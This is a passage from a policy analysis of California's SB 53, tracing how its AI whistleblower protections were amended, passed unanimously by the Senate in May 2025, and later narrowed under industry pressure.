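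None of the amendments to SB 53 reduced the consortium's work or GovOps's estimate of its cost. In an addendum to the fiscal analysis, on CalMatters' page for the bill, the committee's staff called them "author amendments", meaning that Wiener had proposed them and the committee had adopted them.

Wiener changed the definitions of "employee" and "foundation model", though the staff did not summarise the new wording. The old definition of "employee" needed fixing because it contained a phrase left over from SB 1047. The amendments also defined a "labor contractor" as a person or firm that supplies workers to another employer, with or without a contract, to do work that is part of that employer's usual business. This was probably meant to cover agency staff. Someone who tested models in a developer's office every day but was paid by a staffing agency might otherwise have had no protection.

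The amendments extended protection to employees who report a problem to anyone with authority over them. The March version protected an internal report only if it went to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Under that version, an engineer who reported a problem to her own manager might have learned in court that he had no such authority.

The May version also barred developers from using contracts to block reports of a critical risk, or of lawbreaking that section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protected. The March text had not mentioned contracts. The ban extended beyond AI safety, so it would also have stopped a developer from using an employment contract to keep someone from reporting fraud to the authorities.

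Another amendment covered outside firms that help a developer assess or manage critical risk, such as a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities. The developer could not prevent the firm or its employees from reporting a critical risk, or false statements about how one was managed, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or the developer itself. This protection was weaker than the one for the developer's own staff because, as the committee's staff described it, the clause prohibited silencing the firm but not retaliating against it. A developer might still have stopped working with a laboratory that made an unwelcome report.

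Two clauses preserved rights that employees already had. One kept the bill from limiting section 1102.5, so a company could not argue that a special law for AI had replaced the general one. The other made the bill's remedies cumulative, so a dismissed employee could seek an injunction under SB 53 as well as any compensation other employment laws allowed.

The edits labelled technical and conforming apparently included a useful change. The Senate's floor analysis of 27 May describes an anonymous internal process that also takes reports of false or misleading statements, which the March version had left out.

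The bill left the committee with more people able to sue, which is unusual for a fiscal committee, particularly in a year of deficits. The extra cost was probably small because so few companies counted as developers. The committee may also have been a convenient place to fix errors that the Judiciary Committee missed when it passed the bill without discussion.

### The floor vote

The Senate read SB 53 a second time on 27 May and ordered it to third reading, when the whole house votes, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). It put some other bills on a special consent calendar instead, to pass as a batch. SB 53 therefore needed its own roll call, which came the next day.

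The bill needed 21 votes and received 37, with none against. The Senate's September floor analysis lists Sabrina Cervantes, Monique Limón and Eloise Gómez Reyes as having no recorded vote. All three were Democrats, and Cervantes had voted for the bill in committee in March. A missing vote can mean either an absence or an objection.

All ten Republicans, including Dahle, voted yes, based on a comparison of the roll call with the party list in the California State Senate's *Senate Daily File* (2025). In *California Senate advances bill protecting AI whistleblowers*, Miller (2025) described the bill's predecessor, also written by Wiener, as the previous year's "most controversial" AI safety bill.

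Twenty-seven organisations supported SB 53 by 23 May, up from 16 in April. Most were AI safety groups or small technology firms. The new supporters included the University of California, which stood to host CalCompute, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. The floor analysis lists "None received" under opposition. No company large enough to count as a developer under the bill had registered a position.

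### Why nobody voted against it

Neither the floor analysis nor the roll call includes any senator's reasons, so any explanation for the unanimous vote is partly inference, though the available facts fit some explanations better than others.

The best-supported explanation is that the bill was narrow. It applied only to a few very large developers, and it didn't tell them how to build or test their models. Nearly every business in a senator's district could ignore it. The lack of registered opposition fits this explanation well. By contrast, SB 1047 had 165 industry opponents, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation.

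In its recap of the committee's decisions that week, CalChamber attacked SB 7, SB 295 and SB 384 as bills that would raise costs, and complained that SB 7 would burden "employers of every size". It did not mention SB 53. The recap covers only the chamber's priority bills, so the omission doesn't prove that the chamber was indifferent, but a group that was fighting several technology bills at the time did not consider SB 53 worth including.

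The absence of civil penalties may have mattered too, and the September vote offers a rough test of this. By then the bill had publication and reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 29-8 on 13 September, with three senators absent (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)). Only three senators had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight opponents had switched from yes to no.

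That comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the Assembly had added the new duties at the same time and business groups had begun to oppose the bill. The spring version also carried legal risk for companies, since employees could sue. CalChamber objected strongly to another Wiener bill, SB 310, because it gave workers a new right to sue over unpaid wages. SB 310 affected employers in general, while SB 53 affected only a handful, which again suggests that SB 53's narrow reach mattered more than how it was enforced.

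The spending condition is the weakest of the three explanations. CalCompute needed a separate appropriation, which probably made the bill easier to release from the suspense file during a deficit, but this did not affect the whistleblower half. Both policy committees, whose job was to judge the policy rather than the cost, had already passed the bill 13-0. Senators reading the floor analysis would also have seen GovOps's estimate of the consortium's cost.

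Deference to Wiener, who chaired the Senate's budget committee, is an even weaker explanation. On 23 May the Appropriations Committee held two of his bills, one on heat pumps and one on tax relief for moderate-income housing. It split 4-2 on his bill to allow more housing near public transport.

Senators were also busy. Senate bills awaiting a final vote filled more than 280 pages of the daily file for 28 May. A bill with no opponents, no negative votes and a long list of supporters gave them little reason to spend time looking for objections.

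### The opposition arrives

Business groups came out against the bill after the Assembly began expanding it in July. By 9 September, eight were on record against it, including CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Two days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described those three as opposed unless the bill changed, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed outright. Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, supported it.

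The timing suggests that the new duties provoked the opposition, although letters that the Public Press obtained from the Senate Rules Committee show that opponents also strongly objected to the whistleblower protections. Most of those protections had been in the bill since the spring, when no company or trade group formally complained. Perhaps they looked more threatening once employees could report violations of a real set of safety rules, or perhaps the trade groups had not been paying attention.

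Wiener narrowed the bill in early September. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the changes, which included removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, were "to address opposition concerns". The Public Press reported that those protections were rewritten between 2 and 5 September.

The final law protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This still includes an engineer who tests models for help with chemical weapons, but not a contractor who ran the same tests or a colleague on the marketing team who sees her results and reports them. The final law also dropped the protection for outside firms. It kept two of the May amendments, which let covered employees report to a superior and bar developers from using contracts to silence them.

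The change brought some gains. The law lowers the casualty threshold for a reportable danger from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. It also protects covered employees who report that a company has broken the law's own transparency rules. Other employees who report such a violation can probably rely on the general protection in section 1102.5. However, they lack protection for reporting conduct that is dangerous but legal, the gap the sponsors had set out to close.

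### Was the narrowing justified?

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had backed SB 53 since March, told the Public Press that the protections had been "winnowed down" to certain people and certain threats. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, said the broadest possible definition always best protects both the people who speak up and the public.

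The critics' strongest evidence comes from the Public Press, which compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways and found that all of those laws protect contractors. The governor's expert group had recommended covering contractors and third parties as well as employees. Contractors matter particularly in AI, where they often outnumber employees, according to the newspaper.

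The Public Press also concluded that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred, but this seems to be a misreading. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, but that term determines which employees are covered. Those employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and a danger exists before anyone is hurt. Rosenberg's related complaint, that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to predict the scale of a disaster, is stronger, though the law requires reasonable cause, not proof. The complaint applies equally to the version the Senate passed in May, which set a higher casualty threshold.

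Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the fullest defence of the narrowing. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the damage insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He argued that if too many people were protected, more of them would use the protections unfairly. He said Encode wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' concerns about trade secrets and about being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers".

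The worry about unfair claims is reasonable, since each additional protected person could sue. The argument about trade secrets is weaker. Neither the spring bill nor the law protects an employee who goes to a journalist, and a contractor who leaked a company's secrets to a newspaper would have had no protection under the May version either. The law also exempts reports that reach the Attorney General from California's public records act.

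Wiener defended the law as "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about safety practices that may not break any law. He did not explain the September changes, telling the Public Press soon after the bill passed that he could not recall the details. A spokesperson later declined to name the organisations involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet before the vote and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, but the Rules Committee withheld any direct correspondence with his office. Wiener therefore clearly narrowed the bill under pressure from industry, but it is unclear which company or trade group asked him to drop the contractors. In November 2025 he said he had no plans to update the law.
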